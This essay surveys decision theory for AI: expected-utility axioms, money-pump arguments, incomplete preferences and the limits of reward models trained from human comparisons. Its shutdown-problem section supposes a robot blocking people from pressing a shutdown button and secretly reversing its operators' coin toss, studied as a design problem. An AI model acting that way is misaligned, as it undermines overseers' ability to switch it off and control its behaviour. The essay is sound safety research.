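A cautious agent tries to make this value small, and a larger β makes it more cautious. The logarithm never changes which of two prospects has the lower value, so the measure ranks prospects as an exponential utility does and satisfies all four axioms. Santos and colleagues report from earlier research that, in ordinary environments, an optimal policy for this measure depends only on the current state and the time step. If the goal is a nonlinear function of how often the agent visits each state, an optimal policy may also depend on where the agent has been. In one example from Santos and colleagues, a robot explores three rooms and may suffer irreparable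 damage on its way to the third. It does best to try for the third room if β is small and to alternate between the other two if β is large.

Penalizing variance is more troublesome because it breaks independence. Suppose an agent scores a prospect by its mean return minus three times its variance. It prefers a sure 1, which scores 1, to a sure 0, which scores 0. Mixing each evenly with a sure 0 turns the first into a coin toss between 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of −0.25, and leaves the second unchanged. The preference reverses, so the agent would refuse a free coin toss that pays 1 or nothing.

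Bowling and colleagues attribute a problem of this kind to a violation of temporal indifference. In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty on variance, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy unless the state includes the first number, and they conclude that adding it to the state solves the problem.

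That solution makes the right policy optimal but does not reproduce the policy ordering. With the penalty of three, some policies score as follows.

| Choice after receiving 0 | Choice after receiving 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Even coin toss | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.6875 |

The third policy is an even mix of the other two, yet it ranks below both. Under any utility over histories, its expected value would be halfway between theirs, so the ordering breaks independence. Remembering the first payment doesn't change this, because the histories already include it. Bowling and colleagues are right about why the best policy depends on the past, but the reward hypothesis, as they define it, is about the whole ordering.

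### Values with no common scale

Suppose a designer scores outcomes for happiness and justice, and prefers one outcome to another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Outcome A scores 1 for happiness and 0 for justice, while outcome B scores 0 for happiness and 1 for justice. She neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good, so her preferences violate completeness.

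She cannot restore completeness by calling this a tie. Let C score 0 for happiness and 1.1 for justice. C is better than B, but she still has no preference between A and C. If having no preference meant equal utility, A would have the same utility as both B and C, so B and C would have equal utility even though C is better. No utility over histories can therefore represent these judgments. Bowling and colleagues note that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, so a theory of choice does not require this axiom.

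### Preferences about more than histories

An instruction to keep a way back open breaks none of the five conditions. All five concern preferences over prospects of histories, and the storeroom robot's history is the same whether or not the door has locked.

But the robot's owner can include the building in the outcome along with the history. Her utility might then be 0 for any run in which the robot enters a room it can't leave, and 1 for any other run. If she ranks prospects by the expected value of this utility, she satisfies all four axioms. The coherence argument therefore still applies to goals about what an agent could do, but only if outcomes include more than whole histories, which were already broad enough to fit any behavior.

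In the remaining case, a designer cares what the agent would do in states it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that preferences over policies follow from preferences over the histories they produce. Subramani and colleagues show that the designer could not express such a goal even by combining any number of Markov rewards by any rule, because two policies that differ only in states they never visit earn the same return on every reward.

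## Whether a capable AI would be pushed to obey the axioms

Some goals a designer may want a machine to have, such as keeping expected cost under a cap or putting safety strictly first, violate at least one of the four expected-utility axioms. According to the coherence argument, a capable AI would give up such goals to avoid needless losses. Whether this is right depends on how the losses arise and whether an agent can avoid them without changing what it wants.

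### A money pump that survives foresight

A money pump is a series of trades that extracts such a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) builds money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something close to a pump against agents that violate continuity.

In the opening example, an academic negotiates with a dean in 1955. She has been offered a full professorship at $5,000, but the dean could instead make her an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers the more prestigious post when the pay differs by $500, but the higher-paid one when it differs by $1,000. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. If she will pay $20 for each swap to a post she prefers, the dean can move her from full to assistant to associate and back to full, leaving her $60 poorer, as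 in Yudkowsky's pizza example.

This works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows about all three offers, she can see that the second swap will lead to the third, so she stops after the first. She ends up as an assistant professor, which she prefers to her original offer even after paying $20.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now makes her up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the full professorship without paying anything. She reasons backward from the last offer.

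| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Assistant professor | Full professor | Accept |
| Second | Associate professor | Assistant professor, through the third offer | Accept |
| First | Full professor, for $20 | Associate professor, through the second offer | Accept |

Foresight leads her to pay $20 for a job she could have kept for free. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning can cost her more than $1 million.

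The argument assumes that an agent should judge each choice only by what it can still get, ignoring options that are no longer open. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. He also assumes that preferences that force a loss in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the agent is to face that one. That may be a fair standard of rationality, but predicting what machines will do also requires considering how often they will face such situations.

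### A pump against violations of independence

Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both options.

The agent holds a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss, which pays $3 million on heads. She knows that if she reaches the toss, an exploiter will offer her $1 million for the ticket and she will accept. Her ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the original one-in-three chance of $3 million. So when the exploiter offers, before the first stage, to drop the later offer for $1, she pays. She could have kept the original gamble for nothing by refusing both offers.

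### Why no pump leads to a Markov reward

An agent that maximizes a utility over histories is safe from these pumps, even if no Markov reward expresses its goal. A plan's expected utility at the start is the average of its expected utilities after each possible event, weighted by the events' probabilities. Suppose that after an event with probability 0.3, the agent could switch to a continuation worth 6 instead of 5. A plan that included the switch would have been worth 0.3 more from the start, so the original plan was not the best one. An agent that starts with the best plan therefore never has a reason to abandon it, as long as its utility function stays the same and it remembers whatever that function depends on.

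The carpet owner's robot should clean exactly once, but a fault makes it clean at the first step half the time. Its best plan is to clean next if the fault did not occur and return to the dock if it did. Suppose a trader controls a switch that determines the robot's next action and charges a penny to move it. The robot can wait to see whether the fault occurs, then pay at most once, and only when moving the switch saves the carpet from ruin. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, by contrast, the player pays twice to return a switch to its original setting.

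So exploitation gives an agent no reason to adopt temporal indifference, the fifth condition for a Markov reward. If the robot replaced its utility with a Markov reward that ignored earlier cleanings, it would do worse by its original utility.

### Keeping to a cap on expected cost

A cap on expected cost does break independence. In the earlier example, option A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, option B has neither, and the cap is 0.4, so the agent's best plan is to take A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise.

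Suppose the draw comes up A. If the agent now applies the cap again, A has an expected cost of 1, which exceeds the cap, so it draws again. If it acts on the second draw, its overall chance of taking A is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it acts on the third, the chance is 0.064. An agent that could keep reconsidering forever would never take A. Its original plan stayed within the cap and had an expected reward of 0.4, so the agent has done worse by its own standard without anyone exploiting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes this kind of problem as a series of choices that each seem to suit an agent's concerns but together serve them badly.

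An agent that behaves this way follows naive choice. At each point it picks the plan that looks best from there, without considering whether it will carry the plan out.

An agent that uses sophisticated choice takes its future behavior into account, as the academic did with the dean. It sees that it would not act on an early draw, so it makes a single draw at the last moment and loses nothing. But sometimes it can't control the timing, as in the earlier case where chance forces it to take B 60% of the time and the best plan is to take A whenever it can. The agent predicts that once it is free to choose, it will apply the cap again and take A only 40% of the time, which makes its overall chance of taking A 0.16. If someone offers beforehand to bind it to the better plan for a fee of 0.1, it will accept because 0.4 − 0.1 is more than 0.16, even though it could have followed that plan without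 paying.

A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if a different choice would look better later. When the draw comes up A, it takes A. Its expected reward is 0.4 in both versions of the example, and it has no reason to pay anyone to bind it to the plan.

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a reply to money pumps. He considers it irrational for an agent to stick to a plan it no longer prefers, because the agent is then choosing against its own preferences. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to show are irrational.

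This is convincing for the academic. If she resolves to refuse every offer, she will eventually have to turn down an assistant professorship that she prefers to the job she keeps. It is less convincing for the cap, which limits expected cost measured from the start and so also counts the runs in which the draw comes up B. Taking A when the draw comes up A is part of satisfying that cap. The agent prefers not to take A only if it applies the same limit to the expected cost from that moment on, which is a different quantity.

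A resolute agent violates Decision-Tree Separability, because what it should do depends on what might have happened earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to Separability as a general assumption, since an agent that sees a pump coming can refuse the trade. Philosophers may disagree about whether a resolute agent is rational, but designers can build one by working out the whole policy in advance and having the machine follow it.

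### How strong the pressure would be

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers what AI systems will do rather than what rationality requires. He divides the coherence argument into three claims: an exploitation argument supports each axiom, advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility helps predict its behavior. He rejects all three, the third because every behavior maximizes some utility function.

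The claim that a capable AI would be pushed to obey the axioms fails for continuity. An agent that puts safety strictly first will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or anything smaller. Gustafsson finds this almost as bad as being money-pumped, since the price stays fixed while the benefit shrinks toward zero. But each penny buys some reduction in risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that swindlers could easily exploit such an agent. If someone promises it infinite value for £100, the agent must consider that he may be lying and that the money might do more good elsewhere. The hospital robot that ranks patients' lives above any number of errands is therefore under little pressure of this kind to change.

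The argument that AI will avoid exploitation is that developers and AI systems themselves will work hard to make AI competent, and competition will add to the pressure. Bales replies that competition has not made companies coherent. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it has circular preferences even if each member's own preferences are consistent. Companies go on voting this way, presumably because the harm is small or the benefits outweigh it. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because voting shares power among people who disagree, and a single machine may have no such reason to tolerate circular preferences.

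His other points are stronger. Exploitable preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Removing them also gives little protection, because fraud, threats and better information work just as well against an agent that satisfies every axiom. Teaching the system about financial markets, for example, might be a better use of the effort. Maximizing expected utility exactly also takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in enough detail.

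An AI may even have a reason not to make its successor coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle must lack one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will give up resources to get A rather than C, although the original AI prefers C.

Bales still predicts that AI systems will come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they meet often or where people could exploit them. This prediction is believable but much weaker than the coherence argument's conclusion. Even if it is right, a machine would have little reason to abandon an unusual goal that rarely puts it at a disadvantage.

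### Preferences with gaps

The argument for completeness is the most disputed. Suppose someone can't compare an apple with an orange, and still has no preference if the apple costs a penny. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. She might trade her apple for the orange, then trade the orange and a penny to get the apple back, paying for something she already had. But her preferences don't require either trade, so an exploiter who tried this might only swap fruit with her and gain no money.

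Gustafsson designs a pump that does force her to pay. She starts with the apple and faces up to four offers, which end when she accepts one:

1. Keep the apple for one penny.
2. Keep the apple for two pennies.
3. Take the orange for free.
4. Take the orange for one penny.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the apple for free. Gustafsson argues that she should not pass up an option if doing so could turn out worse and could not turn out better. She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so she should take the free orange at the third offer to avoid the risk of paying for it. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between an apple for two pennies and a free orange, and again she might choose either. So she should pay one penny at the first offer to avoid the risk of paying two.

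According to Bales, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no exploitation argument for completeness works for AI. The objection relies on the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. An agent who follows this rule can safely refuse to keep the apple for one penny, because she will not later pay two. She also will not pay a penny for the orange once she has refused it for free. She ends up with the apple or the orange and pays nothing.

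The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A to face two worse options.

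Gustafsson would answer that an option already turned down is a sunk cost and should not affect a later choice. This objection is weaker here than in the case of the academic, because an agent with a preferential gap has no preference for the rule to override. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari, and also concludes from it that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

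The same objection applies to the theorems that defenders of the coherence argument cite. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. So neither theorem establishes that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

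Defenders reply that every theorem has assumptions and that an informal summary need not list them all. One defender offers a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two possible worlds, and never pays on balance for a series of moves that returns it to where it started. Then if it would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. The theorem is correct, but it also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every pair of worlds has no gaps in its preferences. The two sides agree on this, and differ mainly on whether earlier writers made a serious mistake by not stating the assumption.

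Gaps in an agent's preferences also weaken the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and independence rely on completeness. His money pumps against circular preferences and outright reversals, such as the ticket holder's, do not rely on it, so an agent with gaps still has a reason to avoid both.

Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, though he does not defend this at length. An agent with gaps in its preferences might, for example, come to act as if it had none. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) addresses that possibility with a formal version of the rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it and picks any that it did not earlier consider worse than another of them. Petersen proves that a sophisticated agent using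 this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. The same holds for a naive agent if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. In a later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* (listed as forthcoming on PhilPeople), he looks for the most permissive rule of this kind.

The rule does make later choices more predictable. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we know where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water, so its preferences still have a gap. An agent that discovers options it had never considered is a harder case, because the rule can then force it to choose between two things it cannot compare. But Petersen proves that this has a limit. If the options are apples and oranges of various sizes,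 and the agent can compare two fruits only if they are the same kind, the rule will never settle the choice between the best apple and the best orange.

### Leaving gaps on purpose

Thornley wants to use such gaps to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI that does useful work but lets people switch it off. Suppose a delivery robot will shut down either at noon or in the evening, depending on whether someone presses a button. For a given shutdown time, it prefers delivering more parcels to fewer. But it has no preference between any outcome with a noon shutdown and any outcome with an evening one, so it has no reason to spend resources influencing whether the button is pressed.

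The robot can care about parcels and not about the button only if its preferences are incomplete. If it were indifferent between 20 parcels by evening and 9 by noon, and also between 20 by evening and 10 by noon, then 9 and 10 would be equally good, as with happiness and justice, and it would have no reason to deliver the extra parcel.

One critic of Petersen objects that the mule's kind of freedom does not help here, because a robot that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button may then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that his rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds other conditions. One of them, roughly, makes the agent willing to shift probability between shutdown times, and Petersen argues that an agent needs gaps to meet that condition.

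Critics also suggest that an agent with gaps in its preferences could behave like a committee, with one member that cares only about outcomes where someone presses the button and another that cares only about the rest. The members could agree to have the button pressed when that is especially beneficial and left unpressed otherwise. Petersen answers that a single agent with incomplete preferences is not a committee, and that his results show it would gain nothing from such a deal.

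How serious this worry is depends on how an agent with gaps in its preferences should choose between gambles. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that the agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers outcomes the agent likes better, with the same probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot's operators toss a fair coin to decide when to shut it down, and the robot can deliver one more parcel by secretly reversing the result. The principle then has the awkward implication that the robot must prefer to reverse it, since doing so leaves the chance of each shutdown time unchanged.

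| Coin | If the robot leaves it alone | If the robot reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Noon, 9 parcels | Evening, 21 parcels |
| Tails | Evening, 20 parcels | Noon, 10 parcels |

Reversing the coin replaces an even chance of "noon, 9" or "evening, 20" with an even chance of "noon, 10" or "evening, 21". Francis and Gustafsson's principle requires the robot to reverse it. They reject a rival principle, under which the robot could leave the coin alone because it has no preference between the two outcomes in either row. If they are right, a robot with gaps in its preferences could overrule its operators every time without changing the overall odds of an early shutdown. To prevent this, designers would have to forbid such interference separately or make sure the robot always loses something by it.

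## Systems trained on a single learned reward model

Companies that build chatbots usually learn at least part of the reward function from people's judgments of sample answers. They fit a network to these judgments, and the score it gives each answer serves as the reward. The raters may disagree or find two answers impossible to compare, but the scores always put the answers in a single order. The scores therefore omit any gaps or cycles in the raters' preferences, and the fitting method determines what replaces them.

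### From comparisons to a score

This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) describes the early recipe in three steps.

1. Developers take a language model that can continue a text and train it on sample conversations until it answers questions. About 10,000 examples are enough.
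2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, they used 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answers a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

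The reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))].

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If three-quarters of raters prefer the first answer, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

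Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a good poem is worth more than a good tax calculation, which a utility over histories would also have to specify.

### Where the Markov limit still applies

Markov reward cannot depend on the past, but this hardly matters for a single answer. Lambert treats one prompt and one answer as a complete run, with one reward and no discounting, and the reward model processes the whole text before scoring it. If the owner of the two rooms asked a language model to write the robot's schedule, the reward model could give 1 to any schedule with different jobs in the two rooms and 0 to the rest.

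Because each word only extends the text, writing is also one of the tree-shaped environments to which Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk aversion does not apply. They doubted that a designer would know such an environment well enough to use this exception, but a reward model can score texts that nobody has anticipated.

The limit applies again when a developer cares how answers in separate conversations relate. Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask for a poem praising one election candidate and half ask for a poem praising the other. The developer would be equally happy if the chatbot wrote both poems or refused both, but does not want it to write only one. Let w₁ and f₁ be the scores for writing and refusing the first poem, and w₂ and f₂ the scores for the second.

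- The two even-handed policies have totals of w₁ + w₂ and f₁ + f₂.
- The two biased policies have totals of w₁ + f₂ and f₁ + w₂.

As in the two-room example, the two even-handed policies have the same combined score as the two biased ones, so no scores can rank both even-handed policies above both biased ones. Letting the chatbot read longer texts would not help, because the poems belong to different conversations. The company must either reward only one of the even-handed policies or have the reward model score the answers to both requests together.

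The limit can also return when a language model works as an agent on a task with many steps. A long run may produce more text than the network can read at once, so the surrounding software deletes or summarizes the earlier steps. Suppose an agent is allowed to send a customer only one reminder about an unpaid bill, and the record of the first reminder has been lost. A reward model that reads the full log can still penalize a second reminder, but the agent can't tell that the reminder it is about to send is the second. If the reward model also reads only the recent steps, it gives both reminders the same score.

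Subramani and colleagues point out that many earlier reward models took a single transition as input, which assumes that the goal is Markov. The billing agent can be fixed in the same way as the carpet owner's robot, by keeping a note in the text that a reminder has gone out.

### Majorities that go in circles

The restriction to one number is harder to avoid. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, like those of Bales's company board, so no set of scores can match them all.

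The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Each answer here beats one rival two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, so its average is one-half. Equal scores match these averages, but they also predict an even split on every pair, whereas the raters split two to one.

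In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no two answers are exactly tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. This holds for any way of assigning scores, not only Bradley and Terry's. When they randomly drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

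Cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. If at least three raters each choose a ranking of n answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of raters.

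The Luce model does not support Liu and colleagues' broad conclusion that a reward model cannot accurately capture human preferences. In the Luce model, a rater places an answer of weight 2 above one of weight 1 two-thirds of the time, which is what Bradley and Terry's formula gives for scores of ln 2 and 0. A reward model could therefore describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a fixed panel of raters is a small sample, and with enough answers some of its majorities will differ from the population's preferences by chance. Lasting cycles require lasting disagreement like that in the three-group example. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such cycles occur in real data, but their theorem doesn't show how common they are among chatbot users.

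### Small gains against large ones

A reward model can fit the raters' choices perfectly and still favor the answer with the lower average benefit. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. The mean benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But 60% of raters choose A, so the fitted model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

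Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a similar example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

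Each rater's income affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any such influence hidden context. Hidden context also includes the instructions a rater received and passing errors of judgment.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the 40% gained only 1 from B, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher mean benefit, 0.6 against 0.4. No algorithm that receives only the choices can distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context do not always reveal which option has the highest mean utility, even with unlimited data.

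They also identify a kind of noise that does little damage. If each rater's utility for an answer is the mean plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fit normally ranks answers by their mean utility. The 60-40 example doesn't meet this condition because people differ far more about B than about A.

When raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and under it the order of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. B then scores above A, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%. If C is removed, A scores above B, because 60% of raters prefer A to B.

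| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With only A and B in the data, A gets the higher score. Adding C puts B ahead by about 0.3, and the fitted model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. The majority could put A back in front by falsely claiming to rank the answers A-C-B, which would leave A's average win rate at 60% and lower B's to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

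Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how mixing two kinds of judgment affects reward models. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons record which answer is more helpful and others record which is more harmless. They trained reward models on each kind separately and on both together, then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

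| Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained a network to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the better version, judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The experiment used 2023 reward models and did not train chatbots on them, so it doesn't show how often a finished chatbot would give the harmful answers. But it suggests a record of disagreement can be useful even if the developer later reduces it to one number.

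### Answers that raters cannot compare

Bradley and Terry's formula doesn't allow for a rater who can't say which of two answers is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly discard such comparisons, treating them as the rater's failure.

The designer described earlier preferred outcome C to B on grounds of justice but could compare neither with the happier outcome A. If raters share her judgments and toss a coin whenever they can't decide, C wins 75% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 25%. The fitted reward model scores A between B and C and predicts that raters will choose C over A 68% of the time, though none of them prefers C to A. If the developers discard the undecided comparisons instead, the data contain no comparisons of A with B or C, but the model still gives A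 a score.

Drago and colleagues propose letting raters mark two options as incomparable and fitting a list of scores, one for each objective. But they prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements gives a convex fitting problem. In a convex problem, any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. Without that guarantee, an algorithm may settle on a poor fit.

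### What the drift penalty does

The language model does not simply learn to give the answer with the highest score. For each prompt, training aims to maximize

average score − β × (average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]),

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and both averages are over the trained model's answers. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

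The best possible result is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the score and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z and substitute it into the objective. The terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β × (average of ln[π(y)/π*(y)]).

The remaining average is the divergence of π from π*. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

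In the 60-40 example, where A leads B by ln(1.5), the ideal result depends heavily on β and on the starting model.

| Starting probability of A | β | Ideal probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 10% | 1 | 14.3% |

In the first row, the ideal model gives each of the two answers as often as raters prefer it. In the last row, it usually gives the answer with the lower score. If the three answers in the voting cycle have the same score, the ideal model gives each as often as the starting model did.

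Even perfect training does not produce a plain maximizer of the score, because the objective also penalizes departures from the starting model. This objective breaks the independence axiom. Suppose answers A and B have equal scores and the starting model gives each half the time. Always giving the same answer incurs a penalty of β ln 2, whichever answer it is, but choosing between them by coin toss incurs none. The mixture ranks above both of its parts, which is impossible if the objective is the expected value of a utility over answers.

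Subramani and colleagues prove a related result, that a reward minus a penalty on the policy's action probabilities can express policy orderings that no Markov reward can. Their penalty applies the same function in every state, while the drift penalty also depends on the starting model's output probabilities. With either penalty, the only optimal policy can be to play rock, paper and scissors equally often.

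This is not very reassuring. Liu and colleagues observe that the penalty's weight, β, is usually small in practice, and that as it approaches zero, the ideal model gives only the highest-scoring answer. If one answer outscores another by 20 times β, the ideal model will favor it even if the starting model was 400 million times more likely to give the other. The penalty makes the most difference where scores are close.

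### Replacing the score with a game

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most methods assume the raters have a utility function, though some do not. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model does not have to score each answer separately, it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also depends much less than a reward model does on which other answers were in the training data.

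Training then becomes a game between two policies, each optimized to produce answers that are preferred to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can raise its win rate by changing alone. The equilibrium policy is the one with the highest win rate against the opponent that does best against it.

Suppose the three groups with cyclic preferences are not quite equal, and 34% of raters rank the answers A-B-C, 33% B-C-A and 33% C-A-B. The average win rates are 50.5% for A, 50% for B and 49.5% for C. With a negligible drift penalty, a model trained on scores should always answer A, though 66% of raters prefer C to A. At the equilibrium, a model gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better. The equilibrium is also more stable, since a small change in the groups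 shifts it only slightly but can make the score-based model switch to another answer.

The game gives no extra weight to a minority with more at stake. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two answers tie, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by a majority. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium is always to give the fourth. In the 60-40 example, the equilibrium is always to give A, and the 40% who would gain 10 from B get nothing. Training on a reward model with a small drift penalty leads to nearly the same result.

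This method departs further from expected utility than an ordinary reward model does. In the three-way example, the win rate against the worst-case opponent is 34% for always answering A, 33% for B or C, and 50% for the equilibrium mixture. Ranking the mixture above all of its parts again violates independence. During training, the algorithm still receives one number per answer, the probability of beating the opponent's answer, but that probability changes as the opponent changes. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that adding a drift penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium.

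### How developers now combine rewards

Few leading systems still rely on a single reward model. According to Lambert, the makers of the most complex models have not published their full methods, so most of what is known comes from companies that release their models openly.

DeepSeek R1, a model released in 2025, learned largely from automatic checks, such as whether a math answer was correct. Its last stage of reinforcement learning combined these checks with reward models fitted to preferences. More recently, several companies have trained separate specialists for different tasks and then taught one final model to match them. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The final model need not have been trained to maximize any single reward function.

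Many developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer to a particular prompt. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a reward model that reads the criteria with the answers and combines them into one reward. This makes the grounds for a score easier to inspect, but the criteria still need relative weights, even if nobody writes them down. *CDRRM* criticizes earlier rubrics for overlapping criteria. If two of five equally weighted criteria both amount to "is clear", clarity counts twice.

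When scoring a single answer, a developer can combine the criteria as strictly as they like. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing its tests and up to 2 for style. A stylish program that fails would then outscore a plain one that passes, 2 to 1. The developer can prevent this by giving 0 to any program that fails.

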